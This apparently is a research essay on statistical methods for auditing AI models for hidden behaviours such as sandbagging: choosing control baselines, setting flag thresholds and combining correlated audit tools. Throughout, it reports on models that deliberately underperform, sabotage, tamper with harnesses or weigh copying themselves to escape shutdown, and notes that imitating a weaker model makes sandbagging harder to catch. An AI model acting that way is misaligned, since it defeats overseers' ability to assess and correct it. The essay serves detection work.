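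Extreme-value fitting is even less suited to comparing models. The top tenth of 56 controls is five or six models, far too few to fit a tail, and the next clean model might differ from all the controls for some new reason. Pooling the answers of all the controls would give thousands of data points, but the fitted curve would describe unusual answers rather than unusual models. The method is more useful for scores on individual transcripts, since an auditor may have thousands from comparable conditions.

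### Which models make good controls

Ideally, the controls would differ from the target only in lacking the suspected behavior. An auditor usually has to choose among four imperfect kinds: the base model before the suspect training, benign fine-tunes of that base model, models with other implanted behaviors, and the developer's previous model.

The base model is already available, but a single model can't show how much results vary between models. It also lacks everything the target learned in fine-tuning, and a tool may react to any of that, harmless or not. With the introspection adapter, a baseline measured on the base model could instead be too high and hide a real signal, because the adapter reports the most nonexistent behaviors there.

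Comparing against the base model can also miss a behavior that existed before fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested a related case by training an adapter on a base model that already had one of the AuditBench behaviors. For the two behaviors they tried, the adapter described the behavior in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behavior was added after the adapter's training.

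Benign fine-tunes are the closest match to the model being audited. An auditor can make them from the same base model, with the same training method and a similar amount of data, and can make enough of them to measure how much they vary. Shenoy and colleagues had no benign fine-tunes, and they acknowledge that a broader set of controls might show more variation between models.

In the UK sandbagging exercise, the red team could make the three benign models as odd as it liked, provided they scored within five percentage points of their original models on the tests. Such decoys help show what makes a tool fail, but they would overstate how often it fails on ordinary fine-tunes.

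The sandbagging test used models with other implanted behaviors, such as the AuditBench models. They have been fine-tuned, which is an advantage over the base model, but each has a real behavior for the adapter to report. On a flattery model, the adapter may describe flattery in answers where, with nothing real to find, it would have named a behavior from its own training set, such as sandbagging. This would fit with the adapter inventing more on the base model, and it would mean that 15.8% is too low for clean models. The figure could also be too high, because some AuditBench models agree with users who are wrong or pass off rigged code as a solution to an impossible problem, and a judge looking for any deliberate underperformance might count an accurate description of these behaviors as a sandbagging claim. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

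Developers nearly always have their previous model available, and many audits compare against it or against competitors' models. But these models may also differ in ability from the one being audited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated audit that gives models a task and an opportunity to weaken some control over themselves, which the task doesn't require. Several comparison models scored zero on the scenario about copying themselves elsewhere. The transcripts showed that they never considered it because they had not noticed that a scheduled shutdown would interrupt their work. If a newer model notices the shutdown and scores 10%, the rise may reflect better reading comprehension as much as a greater willingness to escape. A previous model may also share the suspected behavior, since developers reuse training data, in which case the comparison would not reveal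 it.

A weaker model is a particularly bad reference for sandbagging, because a sandbagger trained to imitate a weak model can look just like an honest weak model. In the UK exercise, Taylor and colleagues let the blue team compare the five models with a weaker one it knew was benign. But the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, and found that this made sandbagging harder to detect than if they trained a model on instructions to underperform.

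For most audits, the best baselines are benign fine-tunes, with the base model and the previous model as extra checks. If the target stands out from all of them, the choice of baseline hardly matters. If it stands out from only one, the auditor should find out how else the two models differ before attributing the difference to the suspected behavior. Even good benign fine-tunes may not behave like the models that companies deploy.

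### Each behavior and prompt needs its own baseline

A baseline measured for one behavior can be badly wrong for another. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues used an imitator of a model with no hidden behavior. It falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 AuditBench behaviors, but the rate was 16.5% for the other two, self-promotion and trying to form an emotional bond with the user.

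Prasanna and colleagues trace most of those false confessions to the system prompt, which told the model that it had a specific goal and forbade it to deny this. With this prompt, a model with nothing to confess often invented a goal that partly matched the two behaviors, such as maximizing user engagement or promoting its fictional developer. Some invented goals sounded more alarming. When told in a question that it was in a simulation where honesty had no consequences, the benign imitator answered that its goal was to replicate itself and accumulate data.

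Averaged over all 14 behaviors, the false confession rate was at most 3.6%. An auditor who used that average would find a 12% confession rate for emotional bonding suspicious, even though the benign imitator confessed to that behavior more often. Using a separate baseline for each behavior also changes which results look strongest. In a harder test, the researchers made imitators of the AuditBench models that had received the harsher training against confessing. The imitator of the emotional-bond model confessed in 38% of answers, which is 2.3 times its baseline. The imitator of the flattery model confessed in only 19%, but that is more than 12 times its baseline.

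The same study shows how often an open-ended audit can report a hidden behavior in a clean model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers to 50 questions and, without a list of candidate behaviors, either described a hidden behavior or concluded that there was none. It did this for 100 random draws of answers. Under the prompt that forbade denial, it wrongly reported a hidden behavior in 92% of draws for the untouched Llama model and 82% for the benign imitator.

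With softer system prompts, the auditor cleared the untouched Llama more often, but still only about half the time. The rate was 49% of draws when the prompt mentioned a secret goal and asked the model to be open about it, and 53% when the prompt gave the model only a name and a developer. The auditor's own instructions may be part of the problem. They warned that a clean model under such a prompt would still invent a goal, but they also told the auditor to commit to the most likely hidden behavior even if the evidence was weak. Anyone who changes the system prompt or the auditor's instructions should therefore measure the baseline again.

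The situations in the baseline matter as much as the prompts. Leong's detector for memory attacks uses only the log of an agent's tool calls. In the attacks it targets, the agent retrieves a planted instruction from memory and then emails confidential material to the attacker, so the detector looks mainly for a memory lookup followed by an email. It separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). But failed attacks are a poor baseline for a tool meant to monitor ordinary work, where an agent may also look up a deadline in memory and then email a colleague about it.

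Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, and the detector raised an alarm in 41.2% of them. It raised none in the quarter of sessions that had nothing stored in memory, but did so in 52% to 58% of sessions with at least one stored fact. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent their emails without consulting memory and had a false alarm rate of zero. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, which usually checked memory first, the rate was between 76% and 100%. The detector would therefore have looked flawless against a baseline measured on GPT-4.1 and useless against one measured on Claude.

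A model's rate can also change with the tools it has. In the main test, models had to request a stored fact by its exact name. When GPT-4.1 could search its memory by meaning instead, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. An auditor therefore has to give the target and the controls the same tools, as well as matching the models and prompts.

### How drug-safety monitoring handles weak signals

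Drug regulators face a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but regulators don't know how many people took each drug without trouble, so they can't calculate how often a side effect occurs. But they can check whether it makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed this approach on the UK's Yellow Card database in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

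The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)],

where a is the number of reports that mention the side effect for the drug in question, b is the number of other reports for that drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If answers stand in for reports and the suspected behavior for the side effect, the sandbagging case has a ratio of 33.0 / 15.8, or about 2.1.

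Drug-safety researchers usually call a result a signal if the ratio is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts are from what chance would predict) is at least 4, and there are at least three cases. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* also requires the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval to exceed 1. With 100 answers from the target and 100 from each of the 56 controls, the sandbagging case would meet all four criteria, with a chi-squared of about 21 and an interval from 1.6 to 2.8.

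This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chi-squared statistic and the interval treat the 5,600 control answers as one large pool. They allow for sampling error but not for differences between clean models. The figure of 4.7 standard errors depends on there being no such differences.

Small counts need particular care. If three reports mention a side effect and chance would predict half a report, the raw ratio is 6, but a single report more or less would change it by 2. A common remedy is to add a constant to both numbers, which pulls small counts toward a ratio of 1, much as partial pooling pulls a model's rate toward the group average. The Information Component, which *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* uses as a check on its ratios, is usually calculated as

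log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)].

Before taking the logarithm, the correction lowers the ratio for three observed reports against 0.5 expected from 6 to 3.5, but leaves the ratio for 300 against 50 at nearly 6. In an audit, the correction matters most for behaviors that clean models almost never show. If a model gets two yes marks in 200 answers when 0.4 are expected from the controls, the correction lowers the ratio from 5 to 2.8.

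The expected count should come from the controls alone. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* describes the relative reporting ratio, which compares a drug with the whole database, including the drug's own reports. Including them makes little difference in a database of thousands of drugs, but in an audit with one target at 33.0% and one control at 15.8%, including the target's own results would lower the ratio from 2.1 to less than 1.4.

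In drug safety, a signal is a hypothesis to investigate. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile*, a study of a hormone-blocking drug that uses the same cutoffs, notes that confirming its results would require further pharmacological studies. Van Puijenbroek, Van Grootheest and colleagues (2001), in *Determinants of signal selection in a spontaneous reporting system*, observe that only a limited number of the many potential signals in the Dutch reporting system are important enough to need further attention. By this standard, a ratio of 2.1 would be a reason to investigate Cedar and Oak further, but not enough to conclude that either was sandbagging.

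## Setting the threshold for a flag

An auditor who has a model's score and its rank among the controls still needs a rule for when to flag it. Flagging every model that claims sandbagging in more than 20% of its answers would catch most sandbaggers, but it would also flag many clean models. Raising the threshold to 40% would flag almost no clean models but miss most sandbaggers.

Signal detection theory deals with the choice of threshold. According to a history in Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed the theory in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematical papers on ideal detectors, and their colleague Wilson Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets then extended them into a general theory of how people detect faint stimuli. Researchers have since used it to study baggage screening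 and medical diagnosis.

### Two overlapping distributions

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the standard model, in which an observer reduces the evidence in each case to a single number. These numbers follow a normal curve when there is no signal, and a second normal curve with a higher average and the same spread when there is one. The observer reports a signal whenever the number exceeds a fixed cutoff, called the criterion. Because the curves overlap, every criterion produces some errors.

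In the sandbagging case, suppose that clean models' scores average 15.8% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, as they would with 100 answers each and true rates that vary by 8 points. Suppose also that sandbaggers average 33.0% with the same spread, although Shenoy and colleagues tested only two of them. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"):

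d′ = (33.0 − 15.8) / 8.8 = 1.95.

| Flag if claims exceed | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 32% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 82% | 15% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 63% | 5% | 3.5 |
| 35% | 41% | 1.5% | 11 |
| 40% | 21% | 0.3% | 32 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the height of the sandbaggers' curve at that score divided by the height of the clean models' curve. A score of exactly 30% is 3.5 times as likely from a model that sandbags as from one that doesn't. For a score of 33%, the ratio is 6.8. These figures make the tool look somewhat better than it is, because real scores probably have a longer upper tail than a normal curve.

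An auditor usually knows the error rates rather than the curves, and can work backwards from them:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z(p) is the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) = 1 and z(0.01) = −2.33. Every row of the table gives a d′ of about 1.95. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but not how well the tool separates the two groups.

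Without d′, it is easy to mistake a change of threshold for a change in quality. Swets, Dawes and Monahan give an example from breast cancer screening in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000). A radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly recall 20% of healthy women. Acting on a 2% probability might raise these figures to 95% and 50%. The radiologist's d′ would be 1.68 at the stricter threshold and 1.64 at the looser one, so the looser threshold would catch more cancers without the radiologist being any better at reading X-rays.

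The same mistake can make an audit tool look improved. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tests AI auditors that look for tampering in code changes. After extra training, a small auditor model located 83.4% of the planted tampering, up from 48.2%. But it also flagged 81.2% of the planted harmless edits, so its d′ was below 0.1. The paper recommends the trained model for a first screening rather than as the only auditor, but this would save the next reviewer very little work, because about four in five harmless edits would still be flagged.

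A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, so each row of the table above is one point on it. Strict thresholds lie at the lower left and lenient ones at the upper right. Swets and colleagues explain that the slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold. Better tools have higher curves, and a useless tool's curve follows the diagonal.

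The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the behavior scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. If both score distributions are normal with the same spread, the AUROC is the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/√2, which is 0.92 for a d′ of 1.95. The AUROC includes performance at every threshold, even those with false alarm rates of 50% or more, which no auditor would use.

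### The threshold that costs least

To choose a point on the curve, an auditor has to weigh the two kinds of error. The expected cost per audited model is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Dividing by prevalence × cost of a miss does not change which threshold is cheapest. It leaves 1 − sensitivity + W × false alarm rate, where

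W = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The best rule is therefore the one that maximizes sensitivity − W × false alarm rate. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Fox, that this rule flags a model whenever its likelihood ratio exceeds W. Sensitivity is the area under the sandbaggers' curve over all the scores that lead to a flag, and the false alarm rate is the area under the clean models' curve over the same scores. Adding one more score to that set changes the quantity being maximized by the height of the sandbaggers' curve at that score minus W times the height of the clean models' curve. This change is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds W, so the best rule flags those scores and no others.

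If 1% of audited models sandbag and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, W is 99 / 50, or about 2. On the assumed curves, a likelihood ratio of 2 corresponds to a score of 27.5%. This threshold would catch 73% of sandbaggers and flag 9% of clean models. Most flags will be false alarms, and a model that only just crosses the threshold has about a 2% chance of being a sandbagger. The rule still flags such a model because a 2% chance of a miss is about as bad as one false alarm.

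In Landy's version of the formula, the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to clear a sandbagger than to flag it, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a clean model than to clear it. Both costs therefore depend on what happens after a flag. If a flag only leads someone to read 40 more transcripts, a false alarm wastes an afternoon. If a flag delays a release by a month, a false alarm is much worse, and the threshold should be higher. Swets and colleagues note that a decision maker with several possible actions can set a separate threshold for each one.

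Nobody knows the prevalence of sandbagging among real models, and the harm of a false flag relative to a missed case is a judgment. The table shows how far the threshold moves as these two assumptions change.

| Prevalence | Miss costs 10 times as much | 50 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | flag above 45% | 38% | 28% |
| 1% | 35% | 28% | 17% |
| 10% | 24% | 17% | 6% |

In six of the nine cells, the rule would flag a model that scored 33%. The auditor can also work backward from the score to the conditions that justify a flag. A score of 33% has a likelihood ratio of 6.8, so the rule flags the model whenever W is below 6.8. At a prevalence of 1%, this happens when a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, it happens when at least one in about 340 audited models sandbags. Colleagues who disagree about the exact figures may still agree on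 whether these conditions hold.

The likelihood ratio is uncertain too. For a score of 33%, it would be about 156 if clean models' true rates varied by 4 points instead of 8, and 2.6 if they varied by 12. An auditor should therefore measure the spread among the controls before debating how bad each kind of error would be.

A rough estimate of W is usually good enough. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, 10 of which sandbag, and treats each missed sandbagger as being as bad as 50 false alarms (W = 50). The best threshold, 27.5%, gives a total loss equivalent to 224 false alarms. Thresholds of 25% and 30%, which would be best if W were 87 and 29 respectively, each give a loss of about 237, only 6% more. A threshold of 35% gives a loss of 309, and never flagging anything gives 500. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) reports that schemes that reward people for accurate probability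 estimates behave similarly, with rewards changing little near the optimum.

When the tool is weak, even the best threshold saves little. In standard deviations above the clean average, the cheapest threshold is

d′/2 + ln(W)/d′.

As d′ shrinks, the second term grows, and the threshold rises until hardly any model scores above it. With a d′ of 0.5 and the same costs, the best threshold would catch 13% of sandbaggers and flag 5% of clean models, for a total cost of 486, which is less than 3% lower than the cost of not using the tool.

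### Rules that leave out the costs

Many auditors will not quantify how bad a miss would be. They can instead use a method that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed for statistical tests in 1933, which fixes the false alarm rate at an acceptable level and then chooses the rule with the highest sensitivity at that level. Their proof implies that the best rule again flags models whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. The false alarm rate determines the cutoff, so the auditor doesn't need to know the prevalence or how bad each kind of error is.

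An auditor can set the threshold using only clean models, which is this approach's main attraction for audits. The test's sensitivity depends on the form of the hidden behavior, which the auditor doesn't know. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) set a threshold this way in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They test for "sandbagging", by which they mean that a model acts more cautiously than usual when its system prompt says it is being evaluated. The test looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. They set the threshold to flag the most improbable tenth of 171 ordinary models, and call the 10% a "policy choice" about how many clean models an auditor would re-examine needlessly.

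With that threshold, the test flagged 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase made the model more cautious (d′ of about 3.2) and 90% of runs in which the model was more cautious only in its weakest category of harmful request (2.6). It flagged 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout (0.9). The researchers produced all of this behavior with prompts, and they warn that a model trained to sandbag might be harder to catch. That would not change the 10% false-positive rate, which depends only on whether future clean models resemble the 171.

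Choosing a false alarm rate implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. On the assumed curves for the adapter, a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 36% and catches 36% of sandbaggers. At a prevalence of 1%, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who thinks the ratio is closer to 50 but picks a 1% false alarm rate because it sounds rigorous will fail to flag sandbaggers that were worth investigating.

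Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. The NCSS statistics software manual *One ROC Curve and Cutoff Analysis* lists it among the measures people often use to find the best cutoff. It can be calculated without assuming how bad each kind of error is, and it is a quick way to compare tools. But choosing the cutoff that maximizes it is the same as setting W to 1.

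| Rule | Flag above | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Cost ratio that would justify it at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, with a miss 50 times as costly | 27.5% | 73% | 9% | 50 |
| Neyman–Pearson at 1% false alarms | 36.3% | 36% | 1% | 7 |
| Highest Youden's index | 24.4% | 84% | 16% | 99 |

The cost-based rule is the best of these when a flag leads to a decision about one model, because it makes disagreement about the costs of each error explicit. A fixed false alarm rate makes more sense when the audit team can follow up only a certain number of flags, or when nobody can defend an estimate of the prevalence. Youden's index is harder to defend for audits, because using it at low prevalence means treating a miss as far worse than a false alarm, by a ratio that nobody has chosen.

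Some thresholds are based on what the score means instead of on either kind of error. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and flags the fine-tuned model if some new piece of content recurs in at least 60% of its answers on a task. Sun and colleagues chose 60% because they call an attack successful at that rate. Such a threshold is easy to explain and can't be tuned to the controls, but its false alarm rate has to be measured by experiment. They also tested the method on clean fine-tuned models and report few false alarms.

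### Testing the theory on audits of fine-tuned models

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have to detect customers who use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 for this task. The agent could inspect the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a safety benchmark. It then gave the fine-tuned model a whole-number risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes 20 times each, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones.

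With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning at a 1% false alarm rate, but only 6.2% at a 0% false alarm rate (all rates are per audit, not per model). Its AUROC was 0.811.

The 50-point drop in detection depends on a single audit. At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 benign ones. Removing that false alarm required raising the threshold to 10, which only 10 harmful audits (6.2%) reached. Detection with no false alarms would have been 56.2% if the agent had scored that benign audit 8, and zero if it had scored it 10. With some smaller sets of tools, the agent detected more than 40% with no false alarms, which is another reason to give the 6.2% figure little weight.

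Whole-number scores cause this problem because they allow only a few thresholds. An auditor can get a false alarm rate between those of two neighboring thresholds only by flagging some of the tied audits at random. Egler and colleagues also report 60.1% detection at a 5% false alarm rate, but 60.1% of 160 audits is 96.2, which isn't a whole number of audits, so they probably interpolated between the results at two thresholds. Averaging several audits of the same model gives a finer score and breaks most ties.

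The cost-based rule works better with these results than the 0% and 1% figures suggest. A score of exactly 9 occurred in 50% of harmful audits and 1% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. Lowering the threshold until 5% of benign audits are flagged adds 3.9 percentage points of detection and 4 points of false alarms, a ratio of about 1. A threshold of 9 is therefore the best choice for any W between about 1 and 50, which covers most plausible costs. The upper limit of 50 is very uncertain, because one more benign audit with a score of 9 would have halved it.

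The equal-variance model, on the other hand, does not fit. If it did, every point on the ROC curve would give the same d′.

| Result | Implied d′ |
|---|---|
| 56.2% detection at 1% false alarms | 2.5 |
| 60.1% detection at 5% false alarms | 1.9 |
| AUROC of 0.811 | 1.25 |

An auditor who knew only the AUROC would predict 14% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, a quarter of the actual figure, and one who knew only the 1% result would expect an AUROC of 0.96. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the ROC curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1 when plotted in z units. Swets (1986) found that measured curves are close to straight but vary in slope, so such misfits are common. Here, the slope between the 1% and 5% points is only 0.15. Allowing different spreads doesn't fix the misfit, because normal curves fitted to those two points would give an AUROC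 of 0.69.

A more likely explanation is that neither group of scores forms a single bell curve. The agent was certain in many audits of harmful fine-tunes but scored others like benign ones, and one harmful fine-tune was especially hard to detect. One benign model, trained on protein data, scored high because the agent mistook the data for false medical information. Another, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally answered harmful requests it should have refused. When scores are mixed like this, an auditor should report sensitivity measured at the threshold in use instead of deriving it from d′ or the AUROC.

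The 1% false-alarm rate is the least reliable number in the study. Even if the 100 benign audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. They aren't independent, because they are 20 repeats on each of five models, and the agent tends to repeat its mistakes about a model. A sixth benign model could resemble the protein model and get high scores in most of its audits.

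### How many clean models a threshold needs

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report that an operation has never gone badly wrong. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge them to use the "rule of three", which they take from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a complication has a true risk r, the chance of not seeing it in n independent operations is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest risk still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

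(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is above 30.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

For an audit, n is the number of independent clean models, and the event is a false alarm.

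| Clean models tested, none flagged | False alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To claim a false alarm rate below 1%, an auditor therefore needs about 299 clean models with no flags, or 473 with one flag. The limits for 14 and 56 models are slightly lower than those from Leong's more cautious formula. Even if the agent had flagged none of the five benign fine-tunes, its false alarm rate on new models could have been as high as 45%.

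An auditor can set the threshold at the highest control score if the controls are a random sample of clean models. With 56 controls, the auditor can then be 95% confident that the long-run false alarm rate is below 5.2%. This bound no longer holds if the auditor tries several scoring methods on the same controls and keeps the one that flags none of them, because the auditor has used the controls to choose the method.

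No published audit experiment discussed here has 299 clean fine-tunes. An auditor with only 20 or 50 can still set a threshold, but should report the false alarm rate as "below 14%" or "below 6%", respectively, rather than as zero.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the false alarm rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using 95% limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a tool flags 60% of model organisms and none of 56 controls. Using the upper limit of 5.2% as the false alarm rate gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.052, or about 12. A more central estimate, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, is 1/58, or 1.7%, and gives a ratio of about 35. If W were 20, an auditor using the central estimate would investigate the flag, but one using the upper limit would ignore it and miss any hidden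 behavior the model had.

### When a person applies the threshold

A person often makes the final decision after reading transcripts, and people shift their threshold without noticing. Landy cites 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence that people set poor thresholds when targets are very rare or very common. Searchers who seldom find a target miss a larger share of the targets that do appear.

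Some of this shift is reasonable. W rises as prevalence falls, so a searcher who cares equally about both errors should demand stronger evidence when targets are rare. Landy points out that baggage screeners and radiologists are in a harder position, because the rarity of targets justifies a strict criterion but the harm from a miss justifies a lenient one. Auditors face the same conflict, and a reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless transcripts may become stricter without considering the harm a miss could do.

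Auditing experiments can hide this effect because they contain so many bad models. Three of the five models that Bowman classified correctly were saboteurs, and two of the five in the UK exercise were sandbaggers. A reviewer who finds sabotage in half the models will probably read more carefully than one who finds it once a year.

An audit team can estimate reviewers' sensitivity under working conditions by mixing model organisms into the batch, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and measuring the share that reviewers catch. The organisms should be rare. If one model in three is an organism, reviewers will come to expect problems and may flag more clean models than they otherwise would, and the team will learn little about how they review when almost every model is clean.

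## Statistical rules for combining several tools

An auditor could use other tools on Cedar besides the introspection adapter. Several weak results can add up to strong evidence if the tools make different mistakes.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

In the ideal case, the tools err independently given the truth. Among clean models, a high adapter score would then not make a high probe score any more likely, and the same would hold among sandbaggers. (Across a mixed batch the two scores would still rise together, because both respond to sandbagging.) The auditor can then multiply the likelihood ratios:

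odds of sandbagging after the audit = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₖ.

On the curves assumed earlier, an adapter score of 33% has a likelihood ratio of 6.8. Suppose the target's probe score is 3 times as likely from a sandbagger as from a clean model, and its gain from training is 5 times as likely. The three likelihood ratios multiply to 102. If 1% of audited models sandbag, the odds are 1 to 99 before the audit and 102 to 99 after it, a probability of 51%. The adapter alone would have raised the probability to only 6%.

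Many people find it easier to add logarithms, which here gives 1.9 + 1.1 + 1.6 = 4.6. A result equally likely from both kinds of model adds zero, and one more likely from a clean model lowers the total. As before, the auditor flags the model if the product exceeds W. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spreads, independent tools with separations d₁, d₂ and so on have a combined separation of √(d₁² + d₂² + …).

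### Tools that share their mistakes

Audit tools rarely err independently. Suppose that k equally good tools each have a separation of d′, and that any two of them have scores with a correlation of ρ among models of the same kind. The auditor puts the scores on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1 among clean models, and averages them. Sandbaggers still average d′ higher than clean models, but the variance of the average falls from 1 to (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. The combined separation is therefore

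d′ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

The expression in the lower half of the fraction is the design effect again, with tools in place of repeated answers. For tools that each have a d′ of 0.8, the formula gives these separations:

| Number of tools | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Upper limit | none | 1.79 | 1.13 |

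At a 5% false alarm rate, one such tool catches 20% of sandbaggers. Four independent tools catch 48%, but four with a correlation of 0.5 catch only 26%.

Ignoring the correlation causes larger errors in likelihood ratios. In this model, the logarithm of the correct combined ratio for k tools with correlation ρ is the sum of the separate log ratios divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Four tools that each give a ratio of 3 would combine to 81 if they were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 the correct figure is 5.8. At a prevalence of 1%, an auditor who ignores the correlation would put the probability of sandbagging at 45% when it is about 6%.

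Studies of judge models suggest that their errors can be strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

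More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made far fewer errors, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

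It is less clear that choosing judges from different model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar pattern on one dataset but not on another. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But adding weaker judges to gain independence can reduce accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

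All of these figures describe errors on single items, but an audit depends on how tools' scores vary together across models. Those scores are likely to be correlated too. If one judge model labels both the adapter's answers and the ordinary transcripts, a lenient judge raises both scores. Tools that use the same prompts are affected by the same quirks in those prompts, and tools developed on model organisms from one base model may all react to the same traces of fine-tuning.

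The target can also have a harmless trait that affects several tools. In the UK exercise, Baobab's double negatives set off the probes, and training raised its score on the hard science questions. Taylor and colleagues add that an automated transcript reader also flagged Baobab, partly because it interpreted the model's 49.9% accuracy on those questions, so close to half, as deliberate calibration. An auditor who treated these three signs as independent would have been very confident that a benign model was sandbagging.

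The auditor estimates ρ by running every tool on the same control models and correlating the scores. This calculation has to exclude sandbagging organisms, because any two tools that work will look correlated in a batch that mixes organisms with controls. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 56 independent controls is compatible with true values from 0.27 to 0.67, and with 14 controls the true value could even be zero. For the four tools above, the range from 56 controls implies a combined likelihood ratio between about 4 and 11, which is imprecise but much closer to the truth than 81.

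### How prenatal screening combines weak markers

Prenatal screening for Down's syndrome is the most developed example of this approach. In *Maternal serum screening for Down's syndrome in early pregnancy*, Wald, Cuckle and colleagues (1988) measured the hormone hCG in stored blood from 77 affected pregnancies and 385 unaffected ones, matched for the mother's age, stage of pregnancy and storage time. They had already measured alpha-fetoprotein and estriol in the same samples. The typical hCG level was twice as high in affected pregnancies, but the two groups overlapped. A cutoff at twice the normal level would have flagged 55% of affected pregnancies and 10% of unaffected ones.

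Levels of hCG fall during the second trimester, so a raw reading is hard to interpret without knowing the stage of pregnancy. Wald and colleagues therefore divided each reading by the median for unaffected pregnancies at the same stage to get a "multiple of the median". An auditor can likewise divide a tool's score by the median score of controls run with the same prompts and tools.

The next step was to fit a three-dimensional normal curve to each group, including the correlations between markers, and divide one curve's height by the other's. This joint likelihood ratio replaces the product of separate ratios and avoids counting shared evidence twice. Multiplying it by the odds for the mother's age gives her personal risk. For a 35-year-old with a normal alpha-fetoprotein level and low estriol (0.4 times the median), the risk is 1 in 480 if her hCG is normal, 1 in 69 if it is twice normal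 and 1 in 2,800 if it is half normal.

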